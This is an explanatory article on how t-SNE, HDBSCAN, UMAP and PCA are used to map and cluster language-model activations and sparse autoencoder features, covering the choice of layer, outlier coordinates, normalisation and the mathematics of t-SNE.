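# t-SNE and HDBSCAN for Visualising and Clustering Neural Network Representations: How They Work and What They Distort

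## Background: the vectors inside a network and why researchers map and group them

t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) and HDBSCAN (hierarchical density-based spatial clustering of applications with noise) are two general-purpose algorithms for finding structure in large collections of vectors, a vector being an ordered list of numbers. t-SNE draws the collection as a flat picture in which similar vectors tend to land close together. HDBSCAN sorts the vectors into groups and may leave some of them out of every group. Biologists run t-SNE on gene measurements from single cells. Researchers who study neural networks run both algorithms on the vectors that a network computes while it works, hoping to see how the network organises information. A third algorithm, UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection), often takes the place of t-SNE.

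### Activations

A language model is a network that predicts the next piece of a text. It cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes a new vector for every token. Each of these new vectors is called an activation, or a hidden state in many papers.

*Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (Liu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) analysed three models, including GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers and represents each token as a vector of 768 numbers. For the word "bank", the sixth layer's 768 numbers depend on whether the text so far has been about rivers or loans, because the layers mix in information from earlier tokens. Larger models have longer vectors. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo, 2025)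 examined LLaMA-7B, which has 32 blocks of layers and 4,096 numbers per token.

768 numbers fix a point in a space of 768 dimensions, just as two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper. Running 10,000 tokens through GPT-2 Small and keeping the output of one layer gives 10,000 points in that space. Ning and colleagues ran 64 passages of 2,048 tokens each through LLaMA-7B, which gave them 131,072 points for each place in the network where they recorded.

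A person can't tell what a vector of 768 numbers means by reading it, but the relations between vectors are easier to interpret. If a layer gives similar vectors to the names of all twelve months, then its representation, the way it encodes information in its activations, probably reflects something those words share. Researchers may look for such relations without a specific question or to answer one. For example, *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) uses PCA and t-SNE plots of activations from three models to check whether truthful and hallucinated answers form separate clouds. In several of the plots, the clouds overlap heavily.

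### Distance, neighbours, density

Researchers must choose how to measure the similarity of two vectors. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between them, found by squaring the differences between their corresponding numbers, adding the squares and taking the square root. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between them, so it depends only on their directions. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) are 5 apart by Euclidean distance, but their cosine similarity is 1 because the second is twice the first.

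The choice between Euclidean distance and cosine similarity matters for activations because their lengths can vary widely. Ning and colleagues found that in both GPT-2 and LLaMA, the first token of a text has a far longer vector than later tokens do. By Euclidean distance, that token looks like an extreme outlier whatever its direction. If the researcher first scales every vector to length 1, both measures rank neighbours in the same order, because the squared Euclidean distance between two such vectors is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity.

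A point's nearest neighbours are the points closest to it, usually a fixed number of them, such as the nearest 10. Both t-SNE and UMAP start from lists of these neighbours.

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the older and simpler way to flatten a cloud of points. It finds the direction along which the points spread most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining spread, and so on. Keeping the first two directions gives a flat picture. In the review *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025), these two directions held 49.1% of the variance for 23,800 cells from mouse cortex, but only 6.6% for 485,900 paragraphs of the Simple English Wikipedia, which a language model had turned into vectors of 768 numbers. The picture of the paragraphs was a blur. Vectors from language models can evidently spread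 over far more than two directions, and this is the main reason researchers use other methods when they want a picture.

A cluster is, loosely, a group of points that lie closer to one another than to the rest, but algorithms define it in different ways. The popular algorithm k-means assigns every point to the nearest of k centres, where the user chooses k in advance, so each point ends up in a cluster even if it doesn't belong with the others. Density-based methods, such as HDBSCAN, use the number of points in a given volume of space. *Density-based clustering* (Kriegel, Kröger and colleagues, 2011) defines a cluster as a set of points spread over a connected region of high density, with sparser regions around it. Such a cluster can have any shape, and a point in a sparse region need not belong to any cluster.

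One common way to grade a set of clusters is the silhouette score, which de Bodt and colleagues credit to Peter Rousseeuw (1987). For a single point, let a be its average distance to the other members of its own cluster, and let b be its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The point's score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Suppose a point is on average 2 units from the other points in its own cluster and 5 units from those in the nearest other cluster. Its silhouette score is (5 − 2) / 5 = 0.6. If the distances were 5 and 4 instead, the score would be (4 − 5) / 5 = −0.2, which is negative because the point is closer to the other cluster than to its own. Scores range from −1 to 1, and the average over all points is the score for the whole grouping.

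The groups need not come from a clustering algorithm. *DeformAr* (2025), a study of models that find names in text, reports the silhouette score twice for the same activations, grouped once by the correct labels and once by the model's predicted labels. Groups that score high when distances are measured in a two-dimensional picture may score much lower when they are measured in the original space.

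### Two kinds of points

So far each point has stood for a token or, in an image classifier, an image. Researchers also map a different kind of vector, which comes from a tool called a sparse autoencoder.

The tool answers a problem with individual neurons, the single positions in an activation. In a small language model, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text alike. They suspected that the network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in the space. So they trained a second, auxiliary network to rewrite every activation x as a sum:

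x ≈ c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here c is a constant vector, and d₁, d₂ and the rest are directions that stay the same for every token. f₁ is the strength of the first direction in this activation. Training pushes most of these strengths to zero, so a handful of directions accounts for any one token. The full set of directions is the dictionary, and each entry, or feature direction, is one column of the autoencoder's decoder matrix. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons.

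A feature direction has as many numbers as an activation, so the same algorithms can map either, but the maps mean different things. Each point on a map of activations is a token in a context, so more text adds more points, and a cluster is a set of tokens that the layer encodes similarly. On a map of feature directions, each point is a dictionary entry, and a cluster is a set of entries that point in similar directions. The number of points depends on the dictionary size the researcher chose. Bricken and colleagues published an early map of features, a single UMAP plot that shows 4,096 features from one dictionary and 512 from a smaller one.

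Some maps of features plot written descriptions of the features rather than their activations or directions. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) maps short descriptions that GPT5-mini wrote for each feature in a small model. Two features sit close together on that map when their descriptions are similar, even if the network's directions for them are far apart.

### From vectors to tested clusters

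Whichever vectors a researcher starts from, the work usually has the same steps:

1. Choose the vectors: a network, a layer, and the texts or images to run through it, or else a dictionary.
2. Prepare them, for instance by scaling each to length 1 or by trimming the number of dimensions with PCA.
3. Reduce them to two dimensions for a picture, or to somewhat more as input for a clustering algorithm.
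4. Cluster them, so that each point gets a group number or none.
5. Label the clusters by looking at the members and naming what they share.
6. Test whether the groups exist in the original space and whether the network's behaviour depends on them.

Few studies do all six with equal care. Ning and colleagues state explicitly that they prepared the data by using PCA to cut LLaMA's 4,096 dimensions to 512 before drawing any picture. *ConceptViz* (2025) covers more of the sequence. It describes a tool for browsing sparse autoencoder features that draws the picture with UMAP, sorts the features into 10, 30 or 90 clusters, and extracts typical keywords to label each cluster. As a test, the user can turn a feature up or down inside the model and watch whether the output changes.

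Drawing a map and assigning clusters are separate operations that people often confuse. t-SNE gives each point two coordinates but doesn't assign it to a group, so the islands in the picture are groups only in the viewer's judgement. HDBSCAN gives each point a group number and doesn't produce a picture. The confusion comes from published figures, which take the positions of the points from one algorithm and their colours from another source.

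What a match between a map's colours and its islands shows depends on where the colours came from. On the Wikipedia map of de Bodt and colleagues, they came from running HDBSCAN on the two-dimensional UMAP picture, so the match was bound to be good. The researchers warn in the caption that these clusters should be used only as annotation, not in further analysis. They advise against clustering on two-dimensional maps at all, because the clusters will reflect the map's distortions as well as the data. For *DeformAr*, the researchers ran k-means on the full activations, separately from UMAP, so agreement between the two is at least weak evidence of real groups. On other maps the colours are known categories, such as which digit an image shows, and a match means that the vectors carry information about the category.

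### Where the methods came from

Researchers were reducing network activations to a few dimensions before t-SNE and HDBSCAN existed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) traces the practice to Jeffrey Elman, who in 1991 applied PCA to the activations of a small recurrent network and followed their path as the network processed a sentence word by word.

PCA and the related scaling methods of the time were designed to preserve large distances. Hinton and Roweis (2002), in *Stochastic Neighbor Embedding*, introduced SNE, which instead tries to preserve which points are neighbours. This suits data with many dimensions, where the distances between points tend to be nearly equal and a flat picture cannot reproduce them anyway. But SNE crowded points together in the middle of the picture. van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, introduced t-SNE,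 which changes the formula for similarity in the picture to relieve this crowding. They called the picture a map, a term still in use.

HDBSCAN came from separate research on databases. *Density-based clustering based on hierarchical density estimates* (Campello, Moulavi and Sander, 2013) introduced it at a data-mining conference, which gave the paper its ten-year Test of Time award in 2023. UMAP is the newest of the three methods. *UMAP* (McInnes, Healy and Melville, 2018) presented it as a faster alternative to t-SNE that can also reduce data to any number of dimensions, so it can be used to prepare data for clustering as well as to plot it.

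For some years, machine-learning papers used maps of activations mostly as illustrations, to suggest that a network worked well. In 2016, Rauber, Fadel and colleagues tried to learn from such maps in *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks*. They trained image classifiers and used t-SNE to map the activations for 2,000 test images at a time. On photographs of house numbers, each digit formed two clusters instead of the one they had expected. They looked at the images and found that one cluster contained dark digits on light backgrounds and the other contained light digits on dark backgrounds.

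They then tested the idea by reducing every photograph to its edges, which removes the difference between dark and light digits, and training the networks again. Accuracy on test images rose by 3.96 percentage points from 77.38% for the simpler of their two networks, and by 0.65 points from 93.76% for the stronger one. The double islands also disappeared from the map, but this is weak support for the idea, because images that no longer differ in contrast cannot split by contrast. The gain in accuracy is better evidence, although the researchers point out that another form of contrast correction was already known to help sometimes on these photographs.

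In the same paper, Rauber and colleagues also used an easier set of handwritten digits to map a network before training, when its settings were still random. On average, 83.78% of a point's six nearest neighbours on that map showed the same digit as the point itself. The figure was 89.12% for the raw images and 98.36% for the trained network, so most of the visible grouping was already present in the raw images.

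## Choosing and preparing the vectors

t-SNE, UMAP and HDBSCAN all work from distances between points. Before any of them runs, the researcher has already settled which points there are and how far apart they lie, and so which ones count as neighbours. Two people who start from the same network and the same texts can end up with quite different maps because one of them recorded a middle layer and the other the last, or because one left in the first token of every text.

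### Which layer

Some information is easier to read from one layer than from another. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, 2025) trained a simple classifier on the activations of each layer in several language models. Its accuracy peaked between 25% and 75% of the way through the network. On 32 standard tasks such as clustering and retrieval, these middle layers outperformed the early and late ones by 10 to 20%. Next-token prediction, however, kept improving up to the last layer. The middle layers are therefore a sensible place to start when looking for topics or sentiment, while layers near the end are better suited to studying the model's next word.

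A late layer can also look worse than it is. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) compared the cosine similarities of word pairs in four older models with human ratings of how similar the words are. The raw vectors of the final layers often matched the ratings poorly, but putting all coordinates on a common scale made the final layers do about as well as the middle ones. This doesn't explain the classifier result, since a trained classifier can learn to give an oversized coordinate little weight, which cosine similarity can't do. But maps depend on distances, so oversized coordinates can make a late layer look worse there too.

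There is also a choice of vectors within each layer. A layer has two parts: attention, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which works on each token separately. Each part adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. Ning and colleagues recorded both outputs before the addition and found that they occupy separate regions in both PCA and UMAP plots. A map that mixes the two kinds of output will show this split whatever the texts are about. Mixing layers has a similar effect, because vectors in the residual stream get longer with depth. To plot all layers together, Ning and colleagues first had to scale the vectors to length 1, because the late layers otherwise dominated the plot.

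### Which tokens

To map whole texts instead of tokens, researchers need one vector per text. They usually use either the last token's vector or the average of all the tokens' vectors. The last token is a natural choice in models that process text from left to right, because only its vector can contain information from the entire text.

The choice of vectors can determine whether there is any structure to see. *Lost in State Space* (2026) examined Mamba, a language model that carries a running summary of the text, called its state, instead of looking back at earlier tokens. The paper compared ten sentences on unrelated subjects, including cats, quantum mechanics and pizza. Their final states had an average cosine similarity of 0.9999. Averaging the same model's token outputs for each sentence instead gave an average similarity of 0.453.

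Vectors can also be averaged over texts instead of tokens. Ning and colleagues averaged the vectors at each position over all their passages, which removes most of the effect of the passages' content. GPT-2's averaged vectors formed a regular wave, which comes from the vectors that the model adds to mark each token's position.

### How the sample makes groups

Suppose a collection of web pages contains the same legal notice 11 times. A network in normal use computes the same vector for the same input, so the 11 points coincide, and each point's ten nearest neighbours are the other copies. On the map they form an island that has nothing to do with how the network organises information. Near-copies distort the map almost as much. De Bodt and colleagues point out that such islands are useful for finding duplicates the researcher had missed.

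Prompts built from templates cause a subtler problem, because the points may group by the grammar of the prompt. Suppose a researcher inserts 200 city names into each of five sentence frames, such as "The capital of the region is X" and "X is a city in", giving 1,000 points. If the researcher records the vector at the last token, that token is a city name in the first frame and "in" in the second. The map may well show five islands, one per frame, instead of grouping the cities by country. Colouring the points by frame reveals this, and the same check works for source document, text length and position in the text.

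The problem arises most often when many tokens come from one document. Ning and colleagues' LLaMA points came from only 64 passages, and tokens from the same passage share a subject, a style and names. This hardly matters for their questions, which are about layers and positions. For a question about topics, the real sample size would be closer to 64 than to the number of points. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) used a safer design in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*. They cut 50,000 non-overlapping fragments from Wikipedia text, gave the model 100 words of each, and kept one vector per fragment. This design requires a separate run of the model for every point.

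Even a random sample of tokens contains some words far more often than others. In Macocco and colleagues' data, "the" and "a" made up 7.5% of the tokens to be predicted. At that rate, a map of 10,000 random tokens would have about 750 points for these two words. A large island of articles would therefore reflect English word frequencies as much as anything in the network.

### A few very large coordinates

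Consider three vectors:

a = (100, 1, 0)
b = (100, 0, 1)
c = (90, 1, 0)

The nearest neighbour of a by Euclidean distance is b, which is 1.41 away, while c is 10 away. If we drop the first coordinate, c becomes the nearest, at distance 0, and b is still 1.41 away. The first coordinate determines the ranking by itself because a 10% change in it exceeds the whole range of the other two.

Transformers, the kind of network behind most current language models, have coordinates like this. Timkey and van Schijndel drew 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia text and calculated how much each of the 768 coordinates contributed to each pair's cosine similarity. If all the coordinates contributed equally, each would supply about 0.13%. In the last layer of GPT-2, three coordinates supplied 97% of the average similarity. In the second-to-last layer of XLNet, another language model, a single coordinate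 supplied 99.6%. Timkey and van Schijndel called these coordinates rogue dimensions.

A coordinate with the same large value for every token would do limited harm, since it cancels out of Euclidean distances. So Timkey and van Schijndel also tested whether the rogue coordinates drive the differences between pairs. When they deleted one coordinate from XLNet's last layer and recomputed the similarities, the new similarities explained only 2.8% of the variance in the original ones. For GPT-2, the figure was 23% after deleting three coordinates. Yet setting the same coordinates to zero inside either model barely changed its predictions, so a map of the raw vectors would have mostly shown coordinates that the model hardly used.

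*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a different effect, which affects a few tokens instead of most of them. (In the title, an "activation" is a single number in the vector.) In a middle layer of LLaMA2-7B, the largest number was about 2,600, while the median was 0.2. The extreme values occurred in two fixed coordinates, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. In GPT-2 they occurred only at the first token. Setting four of these numbers to zero in LLaMA2-7B made its predictions far worse, but replacing them with their average values changed almost nothing. The model evidently relies on these values, but they carry very little information about the particular text, so little is lost by leaving those tokens out of a map.

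Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, tried every vocabulary item as the first token in seven Llama and Qwen models, and over 98% of items produced the extreme values. In Llama 2 7B, the affected vectors pointed in nearly the same direction whatever the word, so first tokens from 1,000 different texts would form one tight island. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, traced the trigger in six models with 1 to 32 billion parameters to a single coordinate in the input to one feed-forward network. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, a value of about 8.8 in that coordinate leads to outputs of around 400.

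Model design can reduce this effect. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained their own models and found that an extra normalisation step after each block cut the largest value from 3,818 to 520, with no loss in prediction. Plotting a model's vector lengths is therefore worthwhile before deciding what to drop. Very large values can also cause storage problems. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) notes that some values in Gemma 3 exceed the limit of the common 16-bit format float16, roughly 65,500, and turn into infinity.

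Averages over tokens are especially vulnerable to a single very long vector. In the middle layers that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measured, the first token's vector was often 1,000 or more times as long as the others. In a 100-token text, a vector 1,000 times as long as the others is at least ten times as long as the sum of the other 99, even if those all point the same way. Because the first token's vector is nearly the same for every text, the average is too. Ning and colleagues left the first token out of most of their plots.

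The last layer has its own large coordinates. Macocco and colleagues found that in eight newer models, between 4 and 38 of the layer's several thousand coordinates are extreme for most inputs. In most of these models, the extreme coordinates push predictions towards frequent words. Unlike the rogue dimensions of GPT-2, they matter to the output. Setting them to zero cut the next-word accuracy of Pythia-12B from 43.0% to 34.3%. Deleting such coordinates before making a map would discard part of what the layer encodes, which is a reason to rescale them instead.

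### Centring, scaling and the choice of distance

Centring subtracts the average vector from every vector. Standardising does this and then divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, so that all coordinates vary equally. The three example vectors show how much depends on these steps:

| Preparation | Euclidean distance from a to b, to c | Nearest to a | Cosine similarity of a with b, with c | Most similar to a |
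|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.41, 10 | b | 0.9999, 0.9999994 | c |
| Centred | 1.41, 10 | b | 0.91, −0.98 | b |
| Standardised | 3.00, 2.12 | c | −0.58, 0 | c |

Centring leaves all Euclidean distances unchanged, but it changes cosine similarities because it moves the origin from which the angles are measured. In this example it reverses the cosine ranking. Scaling the raw vectors to length 1 removes differences in length, but when one coordinate is large for every token, the scaled vectors still lie close together.

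The right preparation depends on the data, but some evidence favours standardising. Timkey and van Schijndel found that it brought similarities closer to human ratings in nearly every layer of their four models. Centring alone failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue coordinates have a huge variance as well as a large average. Removing the seven directions of greatest variance generally helped but did not fix the last layer of GPT-2.

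Whitening goes further than standardising and also removes the correlations between coordinates. Each vector x becomes

z = Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ)

where μ is the average vector and Σ is the covariance matrix, the table of how each pair of coordinates varies together. Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, applied it to the last layer of GPT-2, where 2,000 random vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.997. Whitening brought the average close to zero. They then repeated a standard test for social bias, which compares cosine similarities between sets of words, in 70 combinations of model and word sets. Over 30% of the results gained or lost statistical significance. A map based on cosine similarity would rest on the same unstable numbers.

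A low average similarity does not prove that the preparation worked. *Beyond coauthorship* (2026), a study of transport research, centred the vectors of its papers, removed the direction of greatest variance and standardised the rest, which moved the median similarity from 0.833 to −0.010. Similar steps would also bring the median near zero for random noise. The comparison with human ratings is better evidence, and Ono and colleagues likewise report gains on word-similarity benchmarks for the models with the most crowded vectors. However, standardising and whitening magnify directions that barely vary, some of which may be mostly noise.

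### When all distances look alike

Even without unusually large coordinates, having many dimensions can make the distances between points nearly equal. A squared Euclidean distance is a sum with one term per coordinate. If the coordinates are independent and similar in scale, the sum grows in proportion to the number of dimensions d, but its random spread grows only with √d, so the relative differences between distances shrink. For points drawn uniformly at random from a square, the standard deviation of the distance between two points is almost half the average distance. It is about 13% of the average in a 20-dimensional cube and about 2% in a 768-dimensional one.

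*Interpreting the Curse of Dimensionality from Distance Concentration and Manifold Effect* (Peng, Gui and Wu, 2024) proves that for independent, identically distributed coordinates, the gap between the farthest and nearest distances, divided by the nearest distance, tends to zero as the number of dimensions d grows. This is called distance concentration, and the paper shows that cosine similarity concentrates as well. Small differences then decide which point is nearest, so a slight change in how the vectors are prepared can reorder a point's neighbours. Concentration also makes dense regions harder to tell from sparse ones, which is a problem for running HDBSCAN in many dimensions.

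Small differences in distance can still rank neighbours correctly, though. In *The Curse Revisited*, Vandaele, Kang and colleagues (2021) consider a point x whose true neighbour y is closer than another point z, and add independent noise to every coordinate. If the true gap between the two squared distances grows more slowly than √d, the observed ranking approaches a coin toss. If the gap grows faster, the observed ranking is almost surely right, even when noise makes up most of every distance. t-SNE avoids part of the problem, because adding a constant to all squared distances does not change its map.

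The coordinates of an activation vector are also far from independent. The intrinsic dimension of a set of points is roughly the number of directions in which one can move from a point and stay among the data. A curled thread in a room has an intrinsic dimension of 1, although it takes three numbers to locate a point on it in the room. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates peak intrinsic dimensions of about 19 to 22 for six models with 768 to 2,048 numbers per token. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) gives a range of 5 to 38 for models with up to 4,096 numbers per token. *Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel* (2021) suggests that low intrinsic dimension is one reason nearest-neighbour classifiers still work on data with many coordinates.

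So concentration in activations is probably closer to the 20-dimensional case than to the 768-dimensional one. The layer also matters. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025) found that intrinsic dimension peaks in the early to middle layers and rises when a prompt's tokens are shuffled. But these estimates typically come from distances between neighbours, so oversized coordinates can distort them too.

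### A preliminary PCA

Many researchers run PCA before t-SNE or UMAP, keeping perhaps 10 to 100 directions, to save computing time and remove noise. PCA keeps the directions with the most variance, which may not be the ones that separate groups. Suppose two equally large groups lie 2 units apart along one direction and do not otherwise vary along it, so the variance in that direction is 1. If 50 other directions have a variance of 4 each, a PCA that keeps 50 directions deletes the difference between the groups, and no later algorithm can recover it.

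Data with an intrinsic dimension of 20 can need far more than 20 PCA components, because PCA uses straight directions and a curved shape can extend along hundreds of them. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) finds that what a single layer adds to Llama's vectors is concentrated in about 500 to 800 of the 4,096 dimensions. By that measure, Ning and colleagues' reduction to 512 dimensions looks reasonable, but a routine reduction to 50 could lose a lot of information.

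Long first-token vectors distort PCA especially badly. Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove a bound which implies that the leading direction of an uncentred PCA, the kind Ning and colleagues use, captures at least M / (M + R) of the total squared length. If the first token's vector has length 1,000 and the other 999 vectors each have length 10, that share is at least 1,000,000 / 1,099,900, or about 91%. The leading direction then describes a single token out of the 1,000, so it makes sense to remove such tokens before the PCA.

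PCA can also improve the neighbours. Vandaele and colleagues linked each cell in a set of gene measurements to its five nearest neighbours, first in all 1,770 dimensions and then after PCA had reduced them to two. The links often connected cells on separate branches of development in the full space, but did so less after PCA. To check the effect on a given set of activations, a researcher can count how many of each point's ten nearest neighbours stay the same after PCA. A low count could mean that PCA removed noise or that it removed signal. If the points have known labels, and the neighbours that PCA brings in share a point's label more often than the ones it drops, the reduction probably helped.

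## How t-SNE turns neighbours into a map

t-SNE doesn't copy distances onto the page. It converts the distances between the prepared vectors into a table of affinities, which are large for close neighbours and practically zero for everything else. It computes a second table from the positions of the points on the map, then moves the points until the two tables agree as well as they can.

### From distances to affinities

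Take one point, i, and centre a bell-shaped curve (a Gaussian) on it. The affinity of another point j is the height of the curve at j, divided by the sum of its heights at all the other points:

p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ≠ᵢ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

Here ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ is the Euclidean distance between the two vectors and σᵢ is the width of the curve. The affinities around point i add up to 1, so we can treat p(j|i) as the probability of picking j in a random draw where points closer to i are more likely to be picked.

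Suppose a point has only two neighbours, at squared distances 1 and 4, and 2σ² = 1. The heights of the curve are e⁻¹ = 0.368 and e⁻⁴ = 0.018. Dividing each by their sum, 0.386, gives affinities of 0.953 and 0.047. The second neighbour is twice as far away as the first but has only about a twentieth of the affinity.

Squared distances of 101 and 104 would give exactly the same affinities as 1 and 4, because the common factor e⁻¹⁰⁰ cancels. Adding a constant to all squared distances therefore has no effect on the map.

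The user doesn't set σᵢ directly. Instead, the user chooses a perplexity, and t-SNE looks for the width that produces it. Perplexity is defined through the entropy H, which measures how evenly the affinities are spread:

H = −Σⱼ p(j|i) log₂ p(j|i), perplexity = 2ᴴ

If k neighbours each have an affinity of 1/k, the perplexity is exactly k, so van der Maaten and Hinton describe perplexity as a smooth count of effective neighbours. In the example, the point has two neighbours, but one has nearly all the affinity, so the entropy is about 0.275 bits and the perplexity about 1.21.

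A wider curve always gives a higher perplexity, so t-SNE can find the right width by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. If the user had asked for a perplexity of 1.5, the search could start like this:

| 2σ² tried | Affinities | Perplexity | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.953, 0.047 | 1.21 | widen |
| 2 | 0.818, 0.182 | 1.61 | narrow |
| 1.5 | 0.881, 0.119 | 1.44 | widen |
| 1.75 | 0.847, 0.153 | 1.53 | narrow |

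It would settle at about 1.65, with affinities of 0.86 and 0.14. On real data, van der Maaten and Hinton give 5 to 50 as typical perplexities, and most software defaults to 30. Every point gets its own width, which is small where the data are dense and large where they are sparse. A point in a tight cluster and an isolated point therefore have the same effective number of neighbours. This removes much of the information about density before t-SNE places any points.

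The affinities are not yet symmetric. The nearest neighbour of an isolated point may belong to a tight group whose members are all much closer to one another, so p(j|i) is large and p(i|j) is close to zero. t-SNE averages the two and divides by the number of points n, so that the whole table adds up to 1:

pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n

In the averaged table, each point's affinities add up to more than 1/(2n), however remote the point is. Using one width for all points would be a simpler way to make the table symmetric, but van der Maaten and Hinton rejected it because an outlier would then have tiny affinities with every other point. Its position would barely affect the fit between the tables, so it could land almost anywhere on the map.

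### The crowding problem

SNE, the predecessor of t-SNE, also used a Gaussian to compute affinities on the map. This fails because a plane has too little room to preserve the distances between points from a high-dimensional space. In ten dimensions, 11 points can all be equally far from one another, while in a plane only three can. The volume around a point also grows much faster with distance in many dimensions. If points fill a disc evenly, a quarter of them lie within half its radius. The share falls to 1 in 1,024 in a ten-dimensional ball and about one in a million in 20 dimensions. Activations in several language models have an estimated dimension near 20.

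A typical point has a few close neighbours and a huge number of moderately distant ones. If the map shows the close neighbours at the right distance, there isn't enough area left for the others, so they have to be placed much too far out. SNE then pulls each of these misplaced points slightly inwards. The pulls are weak, but there are so many that together they draw the points into the middle of the map and close the gaps between clusters.

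t-SNE eases the problem by using a different curve on the map, a Student t distribution with one degree of freedom. For two map positions yᵢ and yⱼ at distance dᵢⱼ, the affinity is

qᵢⱼ = wᵢⱼ / Z, where wᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + dᵢⱼ²)

and Z is the sum of w over all pairs. The curve has a heavy tail, meaning that it falls off slowly. The difference from a Gaussian shows in how far apart two points must be to reach a given similarity, if two points in the same place have a similarity of 1:

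| Similarity | Distance with SNE's Gaussian | Distance with t-SNE's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.52 | 3.00 |
| 0.01 | 2.15 | 9.95 |

Close pairs sit at about the same distance under the Gaussian and Student-t curves. But a pair with a similarity of 0.01 can be 4.6 times as far apart under the Student-t curve, which t-SNE uses, and a circle of that radius has about 21 times the area. This gives moderately distant points more room, and the unwanted inward pull mostly disappears.

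Standard t-SNE uses a t-distribution with one degree of freedom, but *Heavy-Tailed Kernels Reveal a Finer Cluster Structure in T-SNE Visualisations* treats that number as adjustable. An infinite value gives SNE, while values below 1 reduce crowding further and bring out small clusters that standard t-SNE doesn't show.

### Why separated neighbours cost more than false ones

t-SNE measures the mismatch between the two tables with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

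C = Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

This is the loss, the number that t-SNE tries to make small. It is zero when the tables are identical, which a flat map of high-dimensional data can almost never achieve. The pᵢⱼ are fixed and add up to 1, so minimising C is the same as minimising

−Σ pᵢⱼ log wᵢⱼ + log Z

The first term gets smaller when neighbours move together. The second gets smaller when points in general move apart.

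Separating true neighbours raises t-SNE's loss much more than placing unrelated points close together. Suppose a map has 10,000 points and a perplexity of 30, and two of the points each have an affinity of 1/30 for the other. Böhm, Berens and Kobak (2020), in *Attraction-Repulsion Spectrum in Neighbor Embeddings*, found that Z ends up between 50 and 120 times the number of points, so we can use one million for this example. Moving the two neighbours from a distance of 1 to a distance of 10 on the map raises the loss by about 0.000025, some 25 times the increase of about 0.000001 from moving two unrelated points from 10 to 1.

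The penalty for separating neighbours keeps growing with the distance between them, whereas the penalty for placing two unrelated points together is largest when they coincide, which adds only 2 to a Z of one million. When the points can't be arranged perfectly in the plane, t-SNE therefore tends to keep neighbours together, even if some unrelated points end up among them.

### Attraction and repulsion

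To reduce the loss, t-SNE needs to know which way to move each point. The gradient gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and t-SNE moves the point the opposite way. Van der Maaten and Hinton derive it as

∂C/∂yᵢ = 4 Σⱼ (pᵢⱼ − qᵢⱼ)(yᵢ − yⱼ) / (1 + dᵢⱼ²)

t-SNE moves the points on the map as if a spring joined each pair. If pᵢⱼ is larger than qᵢⱼ, the pair is too far apart, and the spring pulls the two points together. If pᵢⱼ is smaller, the spring pushes them apart.

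Splitting the difference into two forces is often more useful. The part with pᵢⱼ is an attraction, which is noticeable only between neighbours in the original space. The part with qᵢⱼ is a repulsion between all pairs of points. It depends only on where the points are on the map, so the original vectors affect the map only through the attraction.

The forces also have different ranges. Attraction is proportional to d / (1 + d²), which peaks at a distance of 1 and is still a fifth of its peak at a distance of 10. Repulsion between a pair is proportional to d / (1 + d²)², which falls to about 1/330 of its peak at a distance of 10. Because attraction acts over long distances, t-SNE can reunite two halves of a cluster that drifted apart early on. SNE has no such long-range force, so it relied on adding random noise to the positions and slowly reducing it. Users often had to run it several times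 to find a noise schedule that worked.

### How the points move

The original version of t-SNE starts by scattering the points at random in a tiny cloud, with a standard deviation of 0.01 in each direction. It then moves them in 1,000 steps, each combining the current gradient with a fraction of the previous movement. Many researchers now start from the points' positions along the first two PCA directions instead, also shrunk to a tiny cloud. The choice of starting positions can affect the map's large-scale layout.

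During the early steps, t-SNE multiplies every pᵢⱼ by a constant, a technique called early exaggeration. Van der Maaten and Hinton used a factor of 4 for the first 50 steps, and the usual setting since a 2014 paper by van der Maaten is 12 for the first 250. The qᵢⱼ must still add up to 1, so they cannot match the multiplied values, and attraction overwhelms repulsion. Neighbours contract into tight clumps, and the empty space between them lets whole clumps move around. When t-SNE removes the factor, the clumps expand into the clusters visible in the map.

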